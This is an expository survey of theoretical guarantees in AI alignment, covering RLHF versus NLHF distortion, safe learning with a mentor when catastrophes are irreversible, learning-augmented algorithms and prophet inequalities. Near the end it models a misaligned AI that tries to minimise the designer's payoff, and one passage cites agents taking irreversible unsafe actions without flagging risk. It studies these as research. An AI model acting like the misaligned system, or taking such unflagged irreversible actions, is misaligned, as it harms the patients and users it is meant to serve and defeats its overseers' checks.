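Aouad and colleagues use one comparison per person but assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. A majority then tends to choose the response with the higher average utility, so win rates give the correct ranking. They tested the method on simulated versions of real users, without requiring symmetry. Its results differed from the population's true preferences 8 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for RLHF. This is encouraging, but a worst-case guarantee that relies on symmetry wouldn't cover a population in which a minority cares intensely and the majority hardly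 cares.

### When RLHF does worse

RLHF can lose more than NLHF because RLHF's scores depend on which pairs people compare. The following example, with β = 4.6, is based on a construction by Gölz and colleagues.

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 14% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

A has the highest average, and it beats C in 57 per cent of their comparisons. But if nearly all the comparisons in the data involve B, C gets the highest score, because it wins 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with B and A wins only 49.7 per cent. RLHF therefore chooses C, even though A is worth 2.8 times as much on average. NLHF uses each pair's win rate, however rare the pair is in the data, and picks B about 88 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.19.

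Language models can easily produce such lopsided data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model may give the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores that RLHF gives to others. Exact copies don't affect NLHF, but near-copies can also affect it.

When the policy is unconstrained, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the NLHF factor. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the NLHF factor. By contrast, the Borda rule has infinite distortion in ordinary elections, so noise in people's choices helps RLHF considerably.

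Requiring the policy to stay close to the reference model removes this protection. Suppose 98.5 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 1.5 per cent value only B, at 1. C is the best response, and RLHF gives it the highest score. But if the reference model produces A and B equally often and C almost never, a policy that stays close to it can in effect choose only between A and B.

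If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. With β = 4.6, B beats C 2.5 per cent of the time and A beats it 2.3 per cent of the time, so RLHF chooses B, even though 60 per cent of people would choose A over B in a direct comparison and A is worth 6.6 times as much on average. In examples like this, the loss grows exponentially with β. For β = 10, the population that Gölz and colleagues use in their proof gives a factor of about 220 for RLHF, compared with 5 for NLHF.

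The exponential bound relies on a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when people compare the reference model's own responses, so the bound doesn't show that RLHF usually fails this badly.

These bounds also assume that designers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If they don't, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any value of β, but the NLHF bound still holds. Gölz and colleagues apply this result to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same kind of scores to people's comparisons. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its top model could in theory be far less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

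### Guarantees for separate groups

A policy that does well on average may still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a system that knows which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings, and can adjust its policy to those groups. They achieve the NLHF factor in every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group.

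If the groups don't overlap, designers can run NLHF on each one. But one person may be a parent, a coffee expert and a remote worker, and receives only one response. Treating every combination of K groups separately could require 2^K policies, each trained on little data.

Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one policy and one weight for each group, and give each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. After each comparison, their method shifts the policies of that user's groups towards responses that do well, and gives more weight to groups whose policies would have done better than the mixture. They prove that, with enough data, no single policy can beat the result by more than a small margin in any group. The straight-line argument then gives the same factor for each group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely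 proportional to the size of the smallest group.

The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. Suppose members would get an average of 0.85 if each received their own favourite response, and 0.80 from the best single policy for the group. Apart from sampling error, the group loses at most this gap of 0.05 multiplied by (the NLHF factor − 1). With β = 4.6, the loss is at most 0.067, so the group's distortion is at most 1.09, compared with the NLHF factor of 2.34. If all members share a favourite and the policy can choose it every time, the distortion approaches 1. If membership is unrelated to what people want, no method can improve on the NLHF factor.

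Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and evaluated the results on other people's ratings. The method's distortion in the worst of six overlapping groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

However, a policy that chose coffees uniformly at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement over NLHF came from avoiding the harm that optimising for the whole population did to some groups. In a second study, which used a language model's ratings of six answers to a question, random choice did much worse, scoring 1.74 compared with 1.36 for NLHF and 1.07 for the group method.

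The theory also doesn't cover the main coffee result, because the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the bound gives no guarantee. With β = 4, the worst-group figures were 1.09 and 1.27, so the advantage doesn't depend on perfectly reliable choices. But the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and other groups might benefit less.

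Designers can also serve minorities by offering several responses. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that a system offering k responses can guarantee a probability of k/(k + 1) that a random user likes at least one of them as much as any rival's response. With four responses the probability is 80 per cent, and no method can guarantee more. Drawing four responses from an NLHF policy doesn't achieve this guarantee. If 51 per cent of people have the same favourite, NLHF always produces it, so the other 49 per cent get four copies of a response they may dislike.

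### What average utility leaves out

Gölz and colleagues say that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for a system that serves many different people. If the best policy averages 0.95, a distortion of 2.34 allows an average as low as 0.41. That could mean everyone gets a mediocre response, or 41 per cent of people get a perfect one and the rest get nothing of value.

Rare disasters barely affect average utility. Since utilities range from 0 to 1, a response that ruins the life of one user in 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.0001. People's comparisons may not reveal the disaster at all. If two medical answers look equally good but one contains a dangerous error, people may choose either equally often.

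The model also treats each prompt separately. If the bound holds for every prompt, it also holds for the average over prompts, but the bound requires the system to learn the right win rates for each one. In practice, the system has to infer them from other prompts and responses. Halpern and colleagues describe how this can go wrong with reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. Even if everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted scores can rank the two in the wrong order, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

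The benchmark, too, includes only policies close to the reference model. If the limit allows no departure from that model, it is the only permitted policy, so every method has a distortion of 1, however harmful the model is. Even with a looser limit, the permitted policies may be able to give the best response only rarely.

Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response, worth 1 to everyone, once in a million attempts, and all its other responses are worth 0.1. A KL limit of about 1.4 bits lets a policy give the excellent response at most 9.5 per cent of the time, so the best allowed policy averages 0.19. The 43 per cent guarantee is relative to this 0.19, not to the 1 that the excellent response is worth. The guaranteed value is therefore 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 people would get from any other response.

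## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent that learns from people's reactions or comparisons makes mistakes while it learns. When Bob was learning which drinks his wife liked, he could always do better the next evening, but a surgical robot that learned the same way might kill its first patient.

### Learning by trying everything

Kosoy (2019) gives a minimal example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every round as long as the agent keeps choosing it. The other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever, whatever it does. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, it must risk the trap on its first choice, so no method can guarantee more than about half of the best possible total on average.

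Most learning theory avoids this problem. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and reset the agent after each one. A third approach compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent in a trap meets that standard whatever it does, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this lenient third standard is dangerous. It requires an agent to eventually do as well as it still can in every environment a computer could simulate. Suppose such an agent has tried something 50 times with poor results. It could still be in an environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. To do well in that environment, the agent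 has to make the 51st attempt, and the same reasoning applies to every later attempt. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about traps, which such an agent has to explore in case they contain treasure.

If some of these attempts have at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k of them is at most 0.99^k, which falls to zero. It escapes only if the opportunities for destruction run out. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. (The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever.)

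An agent that weighs probabilities may sensibly stop exploring. In another of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if that date ever comes. The second action is worth trying at first. If it still gives nothing in round 100, the agent is 99 per cent sure that it never will, and trying it again is not worth losing the 1/2. But an agent that stops exploring no longer has a guarantee that covers every environment.

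### How small risks compound

A catastrophe, as used here, is a mistake that nothing can repair. If an agent avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9 per cent in each round, its chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Over 10,000 rounds, that chance falls to about one in 22,000.

A good ratio in each round can therefore still leave a poor ratio overall. If a careful person avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99 per cent in each round, they have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. The ratio of the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to the person's is above 0.999 in every round, but only 0.41 over all 1,000. To keep the overall ratio at 0.99, the agent could add a risk of only about one in 100,000 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit would be about one in 100 million per round.

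### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) makes this product the agent's objective. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

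The benchmark is the mentor, who need not be perfect. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, which makes it a competitive ratio in another form:

agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe / mentor's chance = e^(−regret)

A total regret of 0.01 means a ratio of 0.99, and a total regret of 1 means 0.37. Learning theory usually requires only that regret per round approach zero, which is far too weak here. If total regret after T rounds is √T, then after 10,000 rounds the regret per round is only 0.01, but the total is 100 and the ratio is e^(−100), which is practically zero. Even a guarantee that total regret never exceeds 1 would allow the agent to cause a catastrophe most of the time.

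Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as T grows. An agent with a longer task ahead has to be more careful from the start, rather than make up for earlier risks later. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero, since otherwise it could ask every time.

Local generalisation, the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations, lets the agent learn from the mentor's answers. If two situations are a distance z apart, using the mentor's action for one in the other changes the payoff by at most L × z, for some constant L. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore too.

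Even so, no agent can meet both requirements in general. In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

With L = 1, a million rounds and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess. In those sections it chooses the risky action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

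The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With as many sections as rounds, local generalisation makes the risks so small that even an agent that is always wrong avoids a catastrophe at least 60 per cent of the time. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks towards zero, a suitable number of sections always exists, and the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

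### When to ask

The impossibility proof relies on mentors whose policies can become increasingly complex as T grows. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe.

One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Rules such as "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two spots and not on the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning if no group of situations is more than a fixed factor more likely than it is under some reference distribution. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a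 finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the spot-size rules do not meet.

The agent's method has four parts:

1. The agent keeps a list of policies that the mentor might follow, with a weight for each. In each round it draws one at random according to the weights and notes the action it recommends.
2. It checks whether the mentor has chosen this same action in a similar situation, meaning one within a distance ε. If not, the situation is unfamiliar, so the agent asks and copies the mentor.
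3. If the situation is familiar, the agent takes the recommended action.
4. In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, the agent asks anyway. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

The random questions limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. Each such mistake adds a risk of at most L × ε, because the similarity check ensures that the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation at most ε away.

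Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalise this method and give settings for ε and the number of random questions. The table applies these settings to situations described by a single number, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total regret | Questions | Share of rounds with a question |
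|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 0.1% |

The agent makes more mistakes over a longer task, but the risk from each one falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe, divided by the mentor's, rises from about 0.9 in the first row to 0.999 in the last.

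### From survival to reward

This model compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent meets. If the agent gets into a situation that even the mentor couldn't handle, the comparison no longer counts against it. Plaut and colleagues correct this by comparing the agent's total reward in an MDP with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. The agent gets only one attempt, and it may be unable to leave some states. If it enters one that the mentor would have avoided, the loss counts in every later round.

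The proof uses three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The first takes an ordinary learning method, designed to see the right answer in every round, and applies it only to the rounds in which the agent asks. If the agent asks in one round out of ten, it makes at most ten times as many mistakes as the method's bound allows for those rounds. The second adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which turns a limit on mistakes into a limit on catastrophic risk.

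The third shows that any agent with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Since the agent never sees the payoffs, it has to be safe for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions that measure how likely an action is to lead to states the mentor would have avoided. Reaching such a state can affect the reward in every remaining round, so the regret in the MDP can be up to T + 1 times the total regret from catastrophic risk. With 100 million rounds and a total regret of 0.01, the agent loses at most about 1 million of a possible 100 million in reward. If the total were 1, the bound would allow it to lose everything, which is another reason total regret has to shrink towards zero.

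The agent doesn't see the rewards either, so its behaviour is the same whatever the reward function is. The guarantee therefore holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the result on half-maximal regret, because the benchmark is a person's behaviour, as it is for a quantilizer. But the agent can't earn much more than the mentor under any such reward function R, because it must also earn almost as much as the mentor under 1 − R.

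### Outperforming the adviser

Kosoy's agent can outperform its human adviser, but it has to know the reward function. It is uncertain only about the environment and the adviser's habits. It gets help by delegating a decision to the adviser and watching what the adviser does, rather than by asking a question.

In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that lower the value achievable in the long run and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The adviser doesn't need to be skilled, since someone who chooses at random would qualify where every action is safe.

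The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and an adviser. At regular intervals, it draws one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible, because the adviser takes only safe actions. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. The agent learns from what happens and discards hypotheses that become too unlikely.

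Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per round, so the agent in effect looks ahead about h = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The agent loses a fraction of the optimal value on the order of h^(−1/4) and delegates on the order of h^(1/4) times. For h = 100 million, the loss is 1 per cent and the agent delegates 100 times, compared with a million questions in the table. However, both figures leave out a factor that grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the bound on the loss is informative only if h is more than about a trillion.

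The first condition also fails if a disaster is already approaching, because even delays that look harmless then lower the achievable value. In another version of the model, Kosoy divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupted. The adviser may lose a little value in dangerous states, but not in safe ones. In corrupted states the agent can't rely on the rewards it observes, and Kosoy treats entering one as a permanent loss. The regret bound also depends on how often disasters occur in dangerous states and how long the best policy takes to reach safety. Under some conditions the agent almost certainly reaches safety, even though the adviser alone would almost certainly fail to.

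Cohen and colleagues assume much less about the environment. Their agent, Mentee, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and it is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor could from the same point, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. But these results hold only in the limit, so they don't show how well the agent does in any given period.

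### Mentors who are wrong, late or unaware

Even an agent with zero regret is only as safe as its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, perhaps nobody should use such an agent for it.

Bad advice can also be worse than none. In simulations for *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), agents learned from experts who were right only some of the time. Experts who chose at random the rest of the time were at worst useless. But if the experts usually acted as though they were in a different world, the agents came to believe they were in that world and did worse than agents with no expert.

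The mentor in these models answers before the agent has to act, but a backup driver in a self-driving car may have less than a second to respond. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies agents that learn from a person who presses an emergency stop when something bad happens. Its theory assumes that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action. This excludes reaction delays, because a person who reacts slowly is responding to an earlier state. The paper includes such delays only in its experiments.

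A mentor may also avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never carry out some dangerous sequences of actions because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. If an agent proposed one, they might approve it. A mentor who chooses the action therefore provides more protection than one who only vetoes the agent's choices. This protection is weaker in situations that only the agent could have created, where the mentor's habits may no longer be safe.

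Agents often fail to flag danger. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined AI agents on tasks such as software engineering and operating a computer. Of the agents' unsafe actions, 75 per cent were irreversible and 97 per cent came with no acknowledgement of risk. In software engineering, agents recovered from 76 per cent of their first mistakes whether or not they noticed them. An agent that asked for help only when it mentioned a risk would have asked about very few of the unsafe actions. Asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar avoids this problem, provided that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations.

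### What counts as familiar

Suppose two patients have identical records, except that one is allergic to penicillin. A distance measure that compares the records entry by entry would place the patients close together, so an agent that relied on it might give both penicillin. Local generalisation holds only if the measure places such patients far apart.

The agent doesn't need to know the constant L or how the measure represents each situation, but it needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant answer. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to copy the mentor without error. Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that no agent can avoid catastrophe in that case while asking only rarely, even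 if the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension.

The number of features that describe a situation matters even more. With n features, the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), because its questions have to cover an n-dimensional space. Ignoring constants, it takes 10,000 rounds to bring this share down to 10 per cent with one feature, and 100 million with three. With ten features it takes 10^22 rounds, or about 300,000 years at a billion decisions a second. Regret per round falls just as slowly. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent a record of past decisions at the start so that it has less to ask about.

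### Acting without a mentor

As AI systems multiply, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has nobody to ask but can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it doesn't abstain, it commits to a ready-made policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

If the policy earns a positive reward under the most familiar conditions, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them, then its reward at a distance z can't be below −L × z. With L = 0.1, a trial at a distance of 3 loses at most 0.3, while a trial at a distance of 1,000 could lose nearly 100.

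An agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. But caution can't help if every situation is extreme. The agent then can't find out whether the policy works without risking an enormous loss, and if it always abstains, it may miss a reward of 1 in every round.

Liaw and Plaut's agent experiments only within a trusted region around familiar conditions, and stops committing to the policy wherever the evidence shows it does harm. The region is larger for longer tasks because the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret per round approaches zero, but the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of features. This guarantee is weaker than one in which total regret vanishes, because total losses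 can keep growing.

Abstaining also has to be safe, which it isn't for a car at full speed or a surgeon halfway through an operation. The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) can instead fall back on a policy already known to be safe. The agent satisfies its safety constraint throughout, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Somebody still has to supply the safe policy, and the agent has to switch to it while switching can still prevent the harm.

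## Can the pessimism be reduced without losing the guarantee?

Many of the figures above come from cases that may never arise. The ratio of 1/8,000 is for a person who cares about a single action at a single moment, and the 400 years Bob may need to learn about tea and coffee allow for every possible sequence of moods.

Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, objects that worst-case analysis treats the input as if an adversary had chosen it to defeat the method. He calls this a "Murphy's Law" model of data and considers it paranoid outside security. One of his examples is the simplex method, which routinely solves linear programs with millions of variables, although it can take exponential time on contrived ones. Under worst-case analysis it ranks below the ellipsoid method, which is much slower in practice.

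A poor method can also have the same competitive ratio as a good one. *Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (2018) gives a clear example from paging. Emptying the whole fast memory whenever space is needed never causes fewer misses than evicting the least recently used page, and usually causes more, but both methods have a ratio of k, the number of pages the memory holds.

One remedy is to state a separate guarantee for each kind of input. Roughgarden shows that if no n consecutive requests involve more than about √n different pages, evicting the least recently used page from a memory that holds 10,000 pages causes a miss on at most about 1 per cent of requests. If the requests are less regular, the ratio of k still holds. The guarantees described earlier similarly improve when rewards are dense, comparisons are noisy or the members of a group agree.

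### Using a forecast without relying on it

An agent may also have a guess about the missing information. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) gives the skier a forecast of the season's length. Following the forecast blindly is optimal when it is right. But a skier who expects a short season and rents throughout can end up paying any multiple of the clairvoyant cost if the season runs long.

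Their rule has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is for at least B days, the skier buys on day λB, and otherwise on day B/λ, rounding up in both cases. With skis at 10 and λ = 0.5, the possible outcomes are as follows:

| Forecast | Buying day | Factor if the forecast is right | Worst case if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | 5 | 14 against 10, or 1.4 | Season ends on day 5: 14 against 5, or 2.8 |
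| Under 10 days | 20 | 1, because the skier only rents | Season lasts at least 20 days: 29 against 10, or 2.9 |

The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the clairvoyant cost if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. These bounds are 1.5 and 3 for λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 for λ = 0.1. Without a forecast, the bound is 2.

Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no deterministic rule offers a better trade-off when B is large. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season and the rule buys on day t. If the forecast is right, the skier pays t − 1 + B against a clairvoyant cost of B, so a factor of at most 1 + λ requires t − 1 to be at most λB. If the season instead ends on day t, the skier has paid the same amount against a clairvoyant cost of only t. The ratio is then at least 1 + (B − 1)/(λB +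 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. They also show that, with randomisation, the best factors for λ = 0.5 improve to about 1.27 when the forecast is right and 2.54 in the worst case.

Trusting the forecast therefore makes sense only if it is reliable enough. If it is right with probability p, the two deterministic bounds average 1 + pλ + (1 − p)/λ. With λ = 0.5, this average is below 2 only if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, λ = 1/3 gives the lowest average, 1.6.

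### A guess at what someone wants

In the example of language lessons, the forecast can be read as a guess at the person's objective, because the number of months is a fact about what the person wants. Kumar and colleagues don't present it that way, but the bounds are the same under either reading. A similar calculation works for the day out. If the agent guesses that the person is a sea-lover and goes to the coast with probability 0.8, it secures 0.9 of the optimum if the guess is right and 0.2 if the person is a walker. Compared with the two-thirds it could guarantee without a guess, it loses two percentage points if the guess is wrong for each one it gains if the guess is right. Guessing that the person is a walker is much less risky, because always going to the mountains secures the whole optimum for a walker and half of it for a sea-lover.

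In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) study voting rules that know everyone's ranking and receive an unreliable prediction of how much each voter values each option. Suppose ten equal groups each have a different favourite place to visit, and all of them rank the lake second. The prediction is that everyone values their favourite and the lake at 1/2 each, so the lake averages 0.5 across all voters and each favourite only 0.05. But if people care only about their favourites, the lake is worth nothing. A deterministic rule with any worst-case guarantee must therefore reject the lake, so when the prediction is right, it chooses a place with a tenth of the lake's average value.

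Without a prediction, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of order m² for m options. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that a rule using a prediction can reduce this to order m if the prediction is right, but the same rule's distortion rises to order m³ if the prediction is wrong. Predicting only the best option, not people's values, gives no improvement unless the rule gives up its worst-case guarantee.

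Randomising avoids most of this loss. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that a rule can toss a coin to choose between the option that looks best under the prediction and the option picked by the best rule that ignores the prediction. This keeps at least half of each guarantee. The same argument works for any agent with non-negative objectives. In the task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, an agent that ignored its guess could secure 1/8,000 of the optimum. With the coin toss, it could secure half the optimum if its guess is right and 1/16,000 if it is wrong.

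A guess can also help an agent decide what to ask. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find a lottery over outcomes that is acceptable to everyone. Good advice about whose objections are likely to matter reduces the number of questions, while bad advice increases the worst-case number by at most a constant factor.

However, these guarantees protect against a wrong guess but not against an incomplete candidate set. Hedging between the coast and the mountains does not help the traveller with altitude sickness. The effect of a slightly wrong guess depends on the problem. In ski rental, the loss grows gradually with the error. If λ = 0.5 and the person wants lessons for 9 months instead of the predicted 12, the assistant pays 14 when the lowest possible cost is 9, a factor of 1.56. But *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that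 in some problems an arbitrarily small error can move performance from the bound for a correct guess to the worst-case bound.

A language model could supply the guess, but Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, warn that this alone gives no guarantee. Free text has no standard measure of error, so someone must first convert the guess into a form that a theorem covers, such as a number of months.

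### When the probabilities are known

A prophet inequality applies to an agent that knows the probability distribution of each value but not the values themselves. Suppose an assistant is looking for a flat for someone. It knows how likely the person is to value each flat at any given amount, and it sees the person's reaction at each viewing, but it must accept or refuse each flat before seeing the next. The benchmark is a prophet who knows all the reactions in advance and picks the best flat. If the values are independent and never negative, the assistant can get, on average, at least half the value that the prophet gets.

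The assistant can do this by accepting the first flat worth at least T, where T is set so that there is an even chance that some flat reaches it. It accepts a flat half the time, which contributes T/2 to its average, and it also collects any excess over T. It reaches each viewing with probability at least 1/2, so on average it collects at least half of each flat's excess. The prophet's average is at most T plus the sum of these excesses, so the assistant gets at least half of it.

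An example in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally* (2018) shows that the factor of 1/2 is tight. The first flat is certainly worth 1. The second is worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The assistant averages 1 whichever it chooses, while the prophet averages 1.99. The ratio approaches 1/2 as the large value becomes rarer and larger. The paper also shows that the assistant needs only one past sample from each distribution to guarantee the same half, if it uses the largest sample as its threshold.

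This guarantee is an average over the possible values, and it depends on the distributions being right. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves that rules with fixed thresholds lose at most V × δ, where V is an upper bound on the total value at stake and δ is the largest error in the probability of any event. With V = 100, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1, which is everything the assistant expected to get. An assistant that waits for the second flat can lose this much, because it gets nothing if that flat is never worth anything.

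When all the values come from the same distribution, the best rule secures 0.745 of the prophet's average. According to *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026), that rule guarantees nothing if the distribution is wrong. A rule that ignores the distribution guarantees about 0.37 whether or not the distribution is right. It rejects roughly the first 37 per cent of offers, then accepts the first one that is better than all of those. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) treats the distribution as a forecast and studies rules that fall between these two. But *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (2025) proves that with n offers, an error of order 1/n can make the forecast nearly useless, so an assistant with a thousand offers would need very accurate probabilities.

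### Staying close to a safe baseline

A clairvoyant benchmark is demanding partly because nobody could match it in practice. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, compare the agent with an existing policy that people already trust, such as the rules that have kept a data centre cool for years. The agent tries to earn more reward than this baseline, subject to a limit on cost after every round h:

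agent's total cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) · baseline's total cost so far + h · b

Here λ and b set the margin the designer allows, so λ no longer measures trust in a forecast. The limit applies in every round of every episode, including the first episodes of training.

The agent can't observe what the baseline would have cost because it isn't following it. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far the agent's actions may depart from the baseline's. Suppose every round costs the baseline 1, which is also the lowest possible cost, and the designer sets λ = 0.1 and b = 0.05. The agent's allowance for extra cost then grows by 0.15 per round. If departing from the baseline's action by one unit can add at most 3 to the total cost, the agent's first action may differ from the baseline's by at most 0.05. If the agent copies the baseline for nine rounds, its allowance reaches 1.5 in the tenth, and its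 action in that round may differ by up to 0.5. When a learned policy proposes an action outside the limit, the agent takes the nearest permitted one.

For this to work, the agent must know how quickly costs and future states can change with its actions, and the baseline must keep small disturbances from growing without limit. An agent that overestimates these sensitivities loses reward but stays within the cost limit, while one that underestimates them may exceed it. Yang and colleagues note that without this knowledge, nobody could guarantee a limit in every round. More training won't recover the lost reward if the best actions lie outside the permitted range.

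This approach can also cover harms that nobody has mentioned. In its simplest form, the allowance depends only on the sensitivities and the lowest possible cost, not on the costs the agent observes, so the limit holds for every cost function within those sensitivities, even one the agent never sees. For a harm that the baseline may not cause at all, the lowest possible cost is 0, so only b provides any allowance. Unlike a quantilizer's bound, this limit holds in every episode. But it doesn't cover harms that begin suddenly, such as those from a drug that is safe at one dose and fatal at a slightly higher one.

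### Choosing between the best and worst case

A designer may also be unsure whether the agent shares their objective. In *Friend or Foe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang study a designer who lets an AI system choose which patients to treat. The system may be aligned and try to maximise the designer's payoff, or misaligned and try to minimise it. The payoff from treating a patient is 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't.

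In the main example, 8 of every 18 patients would benefit from treatment, so the best choice without the AI system is to treat nobody, which has a payoff of 0. The designer can check how many patients the system treats, but not whether it picked the right ones. The designer can also restrict the information the system receives.

| Limits on the system | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
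| Treat 8, unrestricted information | 8 | −8 |
| Treat 3, unrestricted information | 3 | −3 |
| Treat 3, restricted information | 3 | −1 |

With unrestricted information, the designer can improve the best case only by worsening the worst case by the same amount. In the last row, the information may identify patients who are certain to benefit, but it can't identify any group whose chance of benefiting is below one in three. So even a misaligned system must help one of the three patients it treats.

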